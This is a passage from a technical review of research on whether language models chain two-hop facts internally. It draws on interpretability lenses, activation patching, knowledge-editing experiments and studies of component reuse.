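The theorem is less specific to composition than it sounds. Peng and colleagues remark that the same argument applies to a prompt that lists many birthplaces and asks where Einstein was born, if the answer has to appear at the last word of the question. In a one-layer model, the last position receives Einstein's name from the earlier words only through that layer's attention, and no later layer remains to look up his birthplace. This is the simplest case of the layer-order problem, and adding layers removes it. Peng and colleagues say that the result breaks down for models with several layers. They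 also give limits for models with any fixed number of layers, but these rest on unproven conjectures and concern problems that can grow without bound.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the approach to deeper models without relying on conjectures. For any fixed number of layers L, an L-layer transformer can't compute a particular chain of L functions unless its size grows as a power of the prompt's length. A small model can compute it with one more layer, or with only one layer if it writes out its steps.

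That shows that depth matters in principle, but the theorem says nothing about models and prompts of realistic size. It applies only when

H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)),

where n is now the length of the prompt. With two layers, the right side is the 256th root of n. For a two-layer model with the same heads and precision as before, the prompt would have to contain at least 2^4096 tokens, vastly more than there are atoms in the universe.

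These two theorems also concern functions written out in the prompt. A model that recalls facts from its weights doesn't have to move a long list from one position to another, so the theorems can't explain why a model with dozens of layers fails to find the birth year of a book's author. That model has enough steps available, and the experiments with small models suggest that the failure comes from where the facts are stored and what form the bridge entity takes.

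### Can filler tokens make up for the order of the layers?

Filler tokens add no layers, yet they almost doubled Claude Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked for the reason inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the model has to give, for example, the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Filler raised accuracy on such questions from 61% to 70% for DeepSeek and from 69% to 75% for Kimi. Filler placed before the question didn't help, presumably because the model can't use the question at positions that come before it.

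The models used the filler positions to hold intermediate results. When DeepSeek added two recalled numbers with a row of dots as filler, the logit lens showed the first number mainly at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum wasn't, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

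To test whether these states affected the answer, Brauer and colleagues asked the model to add a given number to a recalled one, and replaced the states at the dots with those from a question about a different fact. The answer to the other question rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% on chains of equations supplied in the prompt. The intermediate values appeared at the same sequence of depths as without filler, with later values in later layers, but they were spread over many positions. When the model wrote out its steps instead, each value appeared just before the model wrote it and could then re-enter the first layer as input.

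So filler gives a single pass more room to compute but doesn't carry anything back to an earlier layer. It can't help if the second fact is stored only in layers before the one where the bridge entity appears. It might help the bridge entity appear a few layers sooner, or keep it from getting mixed up with other intermediate results. Brauer and colleagues didn't test these possibilities separately. Either way, if Opus 4 was chaining the facts in the questions it answered correctly only with filler, its weights must already have held both lookups in a workable order. Its failures on those questions without filler then can't mean that an operation was missing, or that the second lookup was only in layers too early to use.

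## When the composed answer is right, did the model compute the step in between?

A model that gives the right birth year for a film's director may have identified the director first, or it may have gone straight from the film to the year. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for this kind of intermediate step inside ordinary pretrained models and found clear signs of it on some tasks and none on others.

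### Eighteen tasks and ten examples

Their collection has 18 tasks, with between 743 and 4,996 examples each.

| First step | Second step | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word to antonym | Translate into Spanish, German or French | 3 | philosophical, practical, praktisch |
| Book, song or film to the person who made it | Birth year | 3 | *Heartbreak Hotel*, Elvis Presley, 1935 |
| Landmark or park to country | Capital | 2 | Taq-i Kisra, Iraq, Baghdad |
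| Person to university | Founding year or founder | 2 | Ezra Abbot, Bowdoin College, James Bowdoin |
| Product to company | Chief executive or headquarters | 2 | NES-101, Nintendo, Shuntaro Furukawa |
| Add 10, add 100, take the remainder after dividing by 20, or turn number words into digits | Double | 4 | 699, 709, 1418 |
| Drop a word's last letter | Reverse it | 1 | responsible, responsibl, lbisnopser |
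| Rotate a colour's hue by 120° | Name the colour | 1 | 8a735a, 598a73, dimgray |

Each prompt gives ten solved examples and then a new input, without naming the task. For songs, the prompt contains pairs like "Heartbreak Hotel" and "1935", and the model has to work out what connects them. Similar prompts test each hop separately.

The small Llama 3 model whose gap ranged from 20% to 100% across these tasks has three billion parameters. The share of examples where it got every hop right did not predict the share where it also got the combination right (r² = 0.00). Here, r² is the proportion of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for.

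Khandelwal and Pavlick compared more models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples of each.

| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% to 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% to 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3, then its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1 | 41% to 31% |
| GPT-4o, then OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini | 49% to 18% |

Press and colleagues found in 2022 that the gap did not shrink as GPT-3 models grew. In these newer families the gap did shrink, but each increase in size reduced it by less. The instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 did no better than the 70-billion-parameter version.

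Surprisingly, the reasoning models still had a gap even though they could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering. Part of the gap probably comes from failing to infer the task from the examples. When Khandelwal and Pavlick began the prompt with an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap remained but fell more steeply with model size and with reasoning, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it. The figures in the table therefore reflect both trouble combining two steps and trouble recognising which steps the examples show.

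### Looking for the intermediate answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick then examined the small Llama 3 on examples where it got every hop and the combination right. Twelve tasks had at least ten such examples. They applied the logit lens at every layer and at every position from the input to the point where the answer begins, and recorded how high the intermediate answer ranked. Their score is the reciprocal of the rank, so first place scores 1 and tenth place scores 1/10. An example's overall score is the highest its intermediate answer reaches at any layer.

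When the model turned a word into its Spanish antonym, the English antonym peaked clearly in the lens in the middle layers, before the Spanish word. When the model went from a film to its director's birth year, the lens showed no sign of the director at any layer. Results could also differ between similar tasks. Whether the lens showed an intermediate number depended on whether the model had to add 10 or 100 before doubling.

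Most individual examples (82%) scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The scale partly explains this split. Llama 3 chooses from about 128,000 tokens, and only ranks 3 to 10 fall between the two cut-offs, so we should expect few examples in the middle even if the strength of the trace varied smoothly. The differences between tasks are more informative. Nearly all the antonym examples in the Spanish task scored high and nearly all the film examples scored low, while the examples of adding 100 and doubling were spread out.

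If the trace shows chaining, then chaining did not make the model much more accurate. Across tasks, the average strength of the trace was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22). When Khandelwal and Pavlick pooled all the tasks, the trace looked fainter in wrong answers than in right ones, but within single tasks, wrong answers often showed a strong trace too. Pooling alone could create the difference if more of the right answers came from tasks with strong traces, and they suspect something like this happened.

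### What is a translation in embedding space?

Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model skips the intermediate step when its word vectors already make the whole task easy. Each token has two lists of numbers, an embedding that represents it when it enters the model and an unembedding that the model uses in its final scoring step. A task is a translation, in the geometric sense, if adding the same list of numbers to any input's embedding gives the right answer's unembedding.

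Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. The numbers here are invented.

| Input | Its vector | Answer | Its vector | Shift needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 2) | Paris | (6, 3) | (5, 1) |
| Colosseum | (3, 1) | Rome | (8, 2) | (5, 1) |
| bogus | (2, 1) | auténtico | (9, 2) | (7, 1) |
| authentic | (4, 1) | falso | (7, 2) | (3, 1) |

Adding (5, 1) to either landmark gives the right capital without using the country. No single shift works for the antonyms. Their average shift is also (5, 1), but adding it to "bogus" gives (7, 2), which is *falso*, the Spanish word for "bogus" rather than for its opposite. In this layout, a shift can translate a word but can't reverse its meaning, so a model would need another method for the antonyms.

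For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick found the best shift from 100 examples, applied it to the rest, and measured how closely the result's direction matched that of the correct answer's vector. Tasks that fitted a shift better showed weaker traces of the intermediate answer (r² = 0.65). In four other models, r² ranged from 0.61 to 0.75.

That is a strong relationship, but it rests on few tasks. If we treat the 12 tasks as independent, a standard 95% interval for the 0.65 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. They aren't independent, since three are the same antonym task in different languages. Results from the other models don't help much, because they come from the same collection of tasks.

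A good fit also doesn't guarantee that the shift finds the right answer. If all the answers to a task have similar vectors, as birth years may, a shift that always lands in the middle of the group will point in nearly the right direction every time without distinguishing one year from another. Khandelwal and Pavlick also measured how well each hop fitted a translation by itself, and their results make this worry more serious. The fit of the second hop, such as from director to birth year, predicted the trace fairly well (r² = 0.51), while the fit of the first hop did not (r² = 0.02). The second hop has the same answers as the whole task but different inputs, so we would expect this result if the relationship depended partly on the kind of answer and not only on a direct route from the input.

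### Does a missing trace mean a missing step?

The logit lens reads one token at a time, so Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the first token of each intermediate answer. This works well for a common word like "practical", but for Martin Scorsese the first token may be just "Martin", which might not rank high even if the model has identified him.

Answers that are years raise another problem. Llama 3 splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, so 1942 becomes "194" and "2". The analysis covers only the forward pass that produces "194", not the later one that produces "2". A film's period may suggest the decade of its director's birth, but hardly the exact year. The model could therefore have used the director's identity mainly when producing the last digit.

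Another lens can also find a word where the logit lens does not. The logit lens assumes that middle layers represent words the same way as the last layer. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-lens measures how small changes to a layer's state affect the words the model produces then or later, and averages these effects over 1,000 texts. It uses the averages to turn a state into a ranking of words.

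*MicroLens* (2026) compares the two lenses on a 34-layer Gemma model, using questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. At the city's name, the J-lens ranked the state among its top five words from about layer 7, while the logit lens did so only from layer 22. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated their analysis with a version of Patchscopes and saw broadly the same traces in each task, but the relationship between the traces and the geometry was much weaker (r² = 0.30). The strength of that relationship therefore depends on the method used to read the model.

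Shi gives an example of how much the position matters. At the end of a phrase like "*Emma* was written by", the logit lens ranked the author among the top ten tokens for 78% of 1,302 works whose authors Qwen2.5-7B knew. In sentences like "The person who wrote *Emma* died in", it found the author at the end of the title in at most 0.1% of cases at any layer from 8 to 26. Yet the model completed 27% of these two-hop sentences correctly.

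Those correct answers could come from direct mappings or from a representation of the author that the lens can't read. Shi fitted a formula on half of the authors to convert the model's states at the description into its states after reading the author's name. Applying the formula to the other half did not improve accuracy. This is evidence against a simple recoding of the name, though the model might still represent the author in a more complicated way. Replacing the state outright with the one for the author's name raised accuracy to 39%, so the model could use a clearer representation of the bridge entity when it had one.

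The prompts may also have favoured direct mapping. They list ten pairs of films and years without mentioning directors, so a model might learn only that each film goes with a year some decades before its release. Khandelwal and Pavlick left the relations out because naming the steps might push a model towards chaining. Either choice is reasonable, but prompts without relations show only what a model does when nothing tells it to take two steps. It may work differently when someone asks for the birth year of a film's director, which names the step in between. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested how written instructions affect accuracy, but not how they affect the internal traces.

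### Does a readable step do any work?

A lens can also reveal a word that plays no part in the answer. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 several tasks involving passages in languages such as Spanish, and in every task they could read the name of the language inside the model. They then swapped the internal representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

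A model can also produce the intermediate answer when it fails to complete the chain. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with one to two billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. The models got almost every individual hop right but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. They typically erred by giving the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. The model seems to have completed the first hop without using the result, though it may also have misread the question.

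Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore used patching to test whether the readable intermediate answers had any effect. They chose pairs of tasks that share a step, such as giving a word's antonym in Spanish and in German. Suppose the model is turning "bogus" into *auténtico*. They replace one of its internal states with a state from a run that turns "philosophical" into the German *praktisch*. If the new state carries the antonym "practical", and the Spanish task uses that antonym, then the Spanish word *práctico* should become more likely.

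Averaged over many antonym pairs, the score for the new Spanish answer rose by 0.20, while the score for the original answer fell by 0.95. The score for the German answer also rose, by 0.24, so the state contained more than the antonym, possibly an instruction to answer in German or the German word itself. The rise in the Spanish answer is still good evidence of chaining, because the run that supplied the state did not require computing that word.

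The case for chaining is much stronger for antonyms than for any other task that left a readable trace. The effects were smaller for the two product tasks, although they were larger on examples with a strong trace than on those with a weak one. In the arithmetic tasks, the patch mainly carried over the other problem's final answer, which doesn't show that the model used an intermediate number.

### When the question names both steps

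In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested 45,595 prompts that spell out the relations, covering 52 combinations of relations. For example, in "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is his mother, Lula.

They tested each hop separately in three sizes of Llama 2. For the first hop, they changed the song to "Thriller", or "singer" to another relation, such as "plagiarist". They then used the logit lens to check whether the model favoured "Stevie" more strongly in the original prompt. For the second hop, they adjusted the internal state slightly in the direction that most increased the score for "Stevie". If the model uses the singer to find the mother, this should move its predictions closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Each test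 would succeed half the time by chance.

| Test, at the best layer | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, different song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, different relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

So the evidence for the first hop was substantial and grew with model size, while the evidence for the second was moderate and did not grow. Yang and colleagues then counted how often both tests succeeded on the same prompt, which they treat as a sign of latent two-hop reasoning. For the smallest model, this happened 46% of the time when they changed the song and 38% when they changed the relation, compared with 25% by chance.

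If success on one hop were unrelated to success on the other, we would expect both hops to succeed in about 45% of the prompts with a different song (0.71 × 0.64) and 40% of those with a different relation (0.63 × 0.64). The observed joint figures are almost the same, so they give no evidence that the two hops tend to succeed together. The tests also didn't require the model to answer correctly, and they measured whether a path exists, not whether it determined the output.

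Results varied widely around these averages. For prompts about the president of the country with a particular national anthem, the first hop passed the test with the changed anthem at least 92% of the time in all three models, and the second hop at least 82%. Yang and colleagues found strong evidence of the full path in up to 23% of the combinations. The bridge entity in the anthem example is a country, as in the SOCRATES questions that GPT-4o answered so well, where a general direct mapping could have explained the high score. The anthem results make it more plausible that models identify the country and use it, though they come from Llama 2 rather than GPT-4o.

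Larger and newer models give stronger results. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changes Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, swaps like this changed the model's top answer to the one that fit the new concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

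The researchers also swapped the answers directly, at different depths, to test whether the representation of "ant" might already contain "6", in which case swapping it in would simply insert the answer. Swaps of intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than swaps of answers, by about 17% of its depth, which suggests that later layers still had to compute the number of legs. The remaining 30% to 46% of cases are harder to interpret, because a swap could fail if the model used a direct mapping or if the J-lens captured the concept only partly.

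### Two routes to Austin

The patching and swapping experiments test whether an intermediate answer affects the final one. They don't rule out a direct mapping that also contributes to the final answer, such as the one Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku alongside the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

The researchers could not interpret the model's neurons directly, because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. So they trained a replacement for part of the model, built from 30 million features that more often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They could then graph which features influenced which others for a given prompt, such as the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

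The graph describes the replacement model, so they tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the Texas features weakened and the model named other states' capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote saying a capital, the Texas features stayed largely unchanged, but the model no longer answered with capitals. They also replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

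The Dallas features were still active in that last test, so the direct path should still have favoured Austin, but the path through the state overrode it. This is good evidence that the model can use the two-step path on this prompt. It doesn't show how much each path normally contributes, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features. Some of their other replacements, which were not US states, had to be activated more strongly to change the answer.

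Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes, so we can't use the Dallas example to estimate how common two-step routes are. But the example does suggest that a model may also have used a shortcut when there is a clear trace of the intermediate answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick's labels "chained" and "direct" therefore better describe what the lens could detect than two exclusive ways of reaching an answer.

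The result also depends on where a researcher intervenes. *MicroLens* reports that in the Gemma model, swapping Texas for California at the word "Dallas" produced "Sacramento", but the same swap failed at the last word of the prompt, although "Texas" was readable there. Copying the whole internal state at that position did work in later layers. The last position evidently held information that affected the answer, but swapping the readable "Texas" wasn't enough to change it. Someone who tried the swap only at the last word could have wrongly concluded that the model never used Texas.

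### Does the intermediate answer come first?

If a model chains its lookups, the intermediate answer should appear before the final one. In tests of Gemma on 25 questions about US states, the J-lens showed the state before the capital at the last word in 92% of cases.

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu and colleagues dispute that this order holds in general. They found the reverse order in Llama 3 8B, both in the averages for four-hop questions and in individual questions. The final answer became readable before the first bridge entity in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. These percentages cover only correctly answered questions on which they could read both entities, which left 116 of the 275 four-hop questions.

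If models recall many related facts early and select among them later, as Liu and colleagues propose, the hops most likely follow their usual order but don't have to. A model can guess the answer early, and later processing may or may not confirm the guess.

The measurements give this account mixed support. Given states from early layers, Patchscopes sometimes produces common names at random, and a country or city among them can match the right answer by luck. When Liu and colleagues kept only the outputs most similar to the question, the average difference on Llama 3's four-hop questions shrank from more than a layer to between about 0.2 and 0.8 of a layer, depending on the filter. In GPT-J, an older six-billion-parameter model, the first bridge entity appeared around layer 5 on four-hop questions and the final answer around layer 9, the order chaining predicts.

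They also disturbed the internal states to see which ones affected the answer. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the end of the question did more damage than disturbing them at the subject, especially on questions with more hops. Disturbing the early layers at the end of the question did much less damage in Llama 3, the model whose average order reversed, so its early answer may often be a by-product of the question's wording. If a long question ends by asking for a continent, for example, there are only a few candidates, and the right one can become readable before the model has worked out anything about the subject.

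An intermediate result that appears late, or that no lens detects, is therefore weak evidence against chaining when the final answer is easy to guess. Arithmetic is a cleaner test because the answer to a problem with arbitrary numbers is hard to guess. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to solve (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without written steps. The J-lens ranked 21 first, then 42 about 8% of the network's depth later, and finally 49 in the last layers. Patching showed that the states at those depths affected the answer.

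## Do different tasks draw on the same stored operation?

Claude Opus 4.5 computed 21 and then 42 while solving (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. This is evidence of chaining, but it doesn't show whether the model reuses operations across tasks, which would require the machinery that doubled 21 to also double numbers in other problems.

Researchers have tested for reuse in two main ways. Some change a stored fact and check which answers change with it, and others look for components that do the same job in more than one task.

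### Editing a fact and asking a combined question

Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a trained model. If the model uses the same stored fact to answer both the plain question and the combined question, editing that fact should change both answers.

A widely used method, ROME, treats the multilayer perceptron in one layer as a lookup table. The subject's name produces a list of numbers k\*, called the key, and the layer's weights W turn the key into an output. ROME works out which output v\* would make the model state the new fact, then adjusts W so that k\* produces v\*. By the update formula that He, Chen and colleagues (2026) give in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, the output for any other key k changes by

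(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) ÷ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*),

where C describes how keys vary across ordinary text. For k = k\* the last two factors cancel and the edit applies in full. For a very different key their ratio is close to zero. This protects other subjects, but it also means that the edit has little effect if a combined question arrives at the same subject with a different key.

The first large tests date from 2023. In one example from *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The model must then name the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters.

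GPT-J could recall all the original facts one at a time, and it answered 40.5% of the combined questions correctly before any edits. After edits with ROME, it recalled 88.3% of the new facts but answered only 7.4% of the combined questions correctly. It could recall every fact needed for the combined question in 84.6% of cases, so it combined them correctly in at most 9% of those cases.

When the model wrote out its steps, its accuracy rose only to 19.9%, half of what it had achieved with written steps before the edits. Writing out the steps should avoid any difficulty with chaining facts inside the model, so the edits must have had some other fault. The model may have recalled a new fact in the test's wording but not in the wording of its own steps.

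Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that separates the two positions an edited fact can take in a two-hop question. Suppose an edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling. The edited fact is the first hop in a question about the profession of Prince's sibling, and the second hop in a question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. The second question tests reuse more closely, because the model has to find the edited fact without reading Prince's name.

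With ROME, GPT-2 XL scored about 38% in both positions. The test counted only edits the model could recall and questions whose other facts it knew beforehand.

### The same edit as a first or second hop

He and colleagues tested how the layer of the edit affects each position in GPT-J. The table shows how often the model answered correctly after ROME edited one of the two facts.

| Layers edited | First-hop fact, plain question | First-hop fact, combined question | Second-hop fact, plain question | Second-hop fact, combined question |
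|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |
| Six layers from 5 to 20 | 97.5% | 23.3% | 91.6% | 39.8% |

Early edits work better for the first hop and late edits for the second, as we would expect if the model looks up the second fact only after it has found the bridge entity. But late edits fail more often on reworded plain questions. In later layers, the subject's key depends more on the wording. The similarity between its keys in two wordings fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25 (1 means the same direction).

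Writing the fact into six layers raised second-hop accuracy to 39.8%. The model may have needed another copy of the fact at the right depth, but the edit also made it overuse the newly taught word. On a separate test, it preferred that word to the right one for 83% of related subjects, compared with 24% after the edit in layer 5. The new word is the right answer to second-hop questions, so a model that overuses it will do well on them without looking anything up. Overusing the word doesn't help on first-hop questions, and there the six-layer edit did slightly worse than the single-layer one.

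AlphaEdit, a newer method, does much less damage. Shi found that it preserved 93% to 99% of three models' correct answers about other subjects. When the edited fact came first, the models answered 46% to 53% of the combined questions correctly, about as often as with their original facts. When the edited fact came second, so that its subject was an unnamed bridge entity, they answered only 2% to 12%. *SUIT* (2025) reports a similar contrast for AlphaEdit on 100 edits from RippleEdits, with 48.2% in the first position and 0% in the second. (Two other methods also scored exactly 0%, so there may have been few questions of the second kind.)

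This is some of the best evidence from model editing against the view that different tasks fully reuse the same stored operation. AlphaEdit changes the answer to the plain question by altering early layers that process the subject's name, and the model seems to bypass that change when it answers the combined question.

### Does a failed edit reveal a second copy?

If a combined question draws on a second copy of a fact that an edit left untouched, the model should still give the old answer after the edit. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures after ROME edits for each of three models, and the models gave the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, they avoided answering or gave a different wrong answer. The sample covers every kind of question in RippleEdits, not only the combined ones, but it suggests that untouched copies explain a minority of the failures.

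When an edited model gives the old answer to a combined question, that answer doesn't have to come from a separate copy of the fact. He et al. found that after an edit, the original answer was still among GPT-J's ten most likely tokens in 46% of cases. They propose that ROME leaves the old association in place and adds a stronger signal that competes with it. If the new signal is weaker in a combined question, the model can still produce the old answer from the same place in the network.

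There is direct evidence that poor edits cause many of the failures on questions where the edited fact comes first. Shi's method trains the bridge state to match the model's state after reading the new name. It raised accuracy on these questions from 30% to between 62% and 71%, higher than the models had scored with their original facts. The models could therefore do the second lookup for many new bridge entities, although no training example had shown it being used with them.

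An average over both positions can hide this. *CaKE*, by Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), trains a model on practice questions that use each new fact, for example by calling Japan "the country colored in green" and asking for its capital. Llama 3 8B scored 57.3% on MQuAKE questions after this training, compared with 17.6% with ROME and 10.1% with AlphaEdit. But most two-hop questions in a later version of MQuAKE end in the edited fact (241 of the 300 that Shi used for one model). Shi found that CaKE scored 27% to 34% on questions where the edited fact supplies only the bridge, no better than plain fine-tuning.

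An edit that changes only the plain answer may therefore depend on one way of reaching the subject, and it doesn't necessarily show that the model has a second copy or a direct mapping.

### Two tasks, mostly the same attention heads

A more direct approach is to find the components a model uses for one task and test them in another. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) did this with GPT-2 Medium in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. In the first task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to somebody, and should continue with "Matthew". In the second, it reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and should give the pencil's colour.

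They used patching to find the attention heads that matter for each task. (Heads are the parallel units in a layer's attention component.) In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, such as "Robert" or "pencil", and others copy a word from the prompt into the answer. Of the 32 heads that mattered for either task, 25 mattered for both. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two randomly chosen sets as large as the ones for these tasks would share about two. Some heads may matter for almost any task, but an earlier analysis found essentially no overlap between the heads GPT-2 Small uses to compare numbers and those it uses for the names task.

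The tasks differed in how the model chose the word to copy. In the names task, three "inhibition" heads steered the copying heads away from the repeated name, and another head lowered that name's score directly. In the colour task, these four heads gave no useful signal, and the model was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced the four heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The copying heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from their behaviour in the names task.

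The 93.7% result shows that the later heads respond to the same signal in both tasks. It doesn't measure what the model could have done alone, since the researchers had to supply the information about which colours were wrong. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may identify the object being asked about too late for the inhibition heads to use that information, which would be another case of the layer-order problem.

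*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) reports a smaller overlap between tasks that look even less alike. The researchers chose eight heads in a small model, Pythia-410M, using only prompts with long strings of letters in varying proportions. They then gave the model sixteen short reports, such as "the item is not closed", and asked which state had more support. Switching off the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. On the letter prompts, heads chosen for one order of the letters sometimes had little of the expected effect with another order, so shared heads may work only under certain conditions.

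### Separate parts inside one task

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for reusable parts at a different scale. They trained networks to pick the odd one out of four images. In the other three, one shape was inside another and touching it. A network could solve this by learning "inside" and "touching" separately, or by learning only a single template for both together.

The researchers searched each trained network for a small set of weights that could detect "inside" but not "touching". They then removed those weights from the full network. If the network had learned two separate parts, removing these weights should damage its judgement of "inside" much more than its judgement of "touching".

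This pattern appeared often, including in a small language model trained on grammatical agreement. But in a vision network that judged number and touching, "touching" occupied a small separate part while "number" was spread out. Some results were also no clearer than those from untrained networks. Pretraining separated the parts more consistently in the language model but not in the vision networks.

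These tasks require meeting several conditions at once rather than applying operations in sequence, and even if a network has separate parts for one task, it may not use them in others. Lepori and colleagues cite an earlier study by Csordás and colleagues (2021), in which a network trained on both addition and multiplication used different sets of weights for each. Csordás and colleagues also found that weights that solved one portion of a compositional dataset often failed on another. They didn't look for the weights behind a single operation such as "repeat", however, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

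### The same function in several programming languages

Programming is a good test of reuse because a function such as adding up a number's digits is the same in Java and Haskell, although the code looks different. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models represent the function separately from the language.

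The researchers first had a model read a description of a program followed by some neutral text. They then blocked its access to the description, so it had to write the program from what it had stored at the neutral text. Of 26 models, the strongest at coding could often still write the program. The researchers chose three of these, two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-27B, and added a recurrent model, RWKV-7.

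Suppose the stored state specifies a Java program that adds digits, and we want one that multiplies them. The researchers calculate the change from other languages:

change = average over the other languages of (state for multiplying − state for adding).

When the researchers added this change to the Java state, the model usually wrote a Java program that passed tests for the new function. Adding a change of language calculated from other functions also worked, as did starting from a prompt that specified neither function nor language and adding one change of each kind. Adding a third change, from loops to recursion or the reverse, worked much less often. None of this worked in Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code.

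This is strong evidence of a shared representation, because a change calculated without any Java had the correct effect on Java code. But the experiments used only four functions, and the descriptions had the same wording in every language, which probably helped. Strategy was also not completely separated from language, since a change of strategy calculated from Haskell led one model to write valid Java in a style typical of Haskell.

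Christensen and colleagues also offer an explanation of when sharing should arise. Suppose K languages express the same functions, and a model needs s dimensions to represent the function and u to represent the details of each language. Representing the function separately in every language takes K(s + u) dimensions, while representing it once takes s + Ku. With K = 20, s = 10 and u = 5, separate representations take 300 dimensions and a shared one takes 110.

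One test of this idea used small transformers trained on artificial data. Three "functions" generated sequences of symbols, and eight "languages" determined how those sequences were written. One transformer could attend only to the last eight positions, so it had to pass information forward. Combined changes of function and language succeeded in 99% of trials. Another transformer could attend to everything and predicted the data equally well, but the same changes succeeded in only 9% of trials. That model may have kept a shared representation somewhere else, because it could always attend to the original text. So common structure in the data may encourage sharing, but accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a shared state at the place a researcher examines.

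The saving in dimensions doesn't carry over directly to two-hop facts, because it concerns how a model represents information at one point in the network, and a birth-year lookup may have to run at two depths.

### Wrong answers that name the bridge entity

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* examines this question at the level of single neurons, the smallest units in the multilayer perceptrons. Its three small models combined only about half of the chains, and when they failed, they typically output the bridge entity.

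The researcher also caused this mistake deliberately. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar and the bridge entity is Simba. For each chain that a model answered correctly, the researcher set 12 selected neurons at the last word of the question to the values they have when the model is asked only for the first hop. Across the three models, the answer then began with the bridge entity in 26 of 32 cases. Changing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

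Changing the same 12 neurons also worked on other wordings of the same chain but had little effect on other chains. On the same chain, the change typically shifted the scores by 1.5 to 1.9 times the right answer's lead over the bridge entity, enough to reverse that lead. On other chains, the shift was typically only 0.09 to 0.18 times the lead.

That result may not mean that each chain has separate machinery. The selection favoured neurons that distinguish one particular answer from one particular bridge entity, so it could easily have missed a general lookup that serves many chains. A better test would be to select neurons using one question whose last step is finding a country's capital, then try them on other questions with the same last step.

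An effect that transfers to many questions also does not prove that those questions reuse the same stored operation. In a separate experiment on capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the right answer's lead by 27%, and the effect carried over to new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with their values from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. Their activity was nearly the same across questions, so they helped with every question without carrying information about any particular capital.

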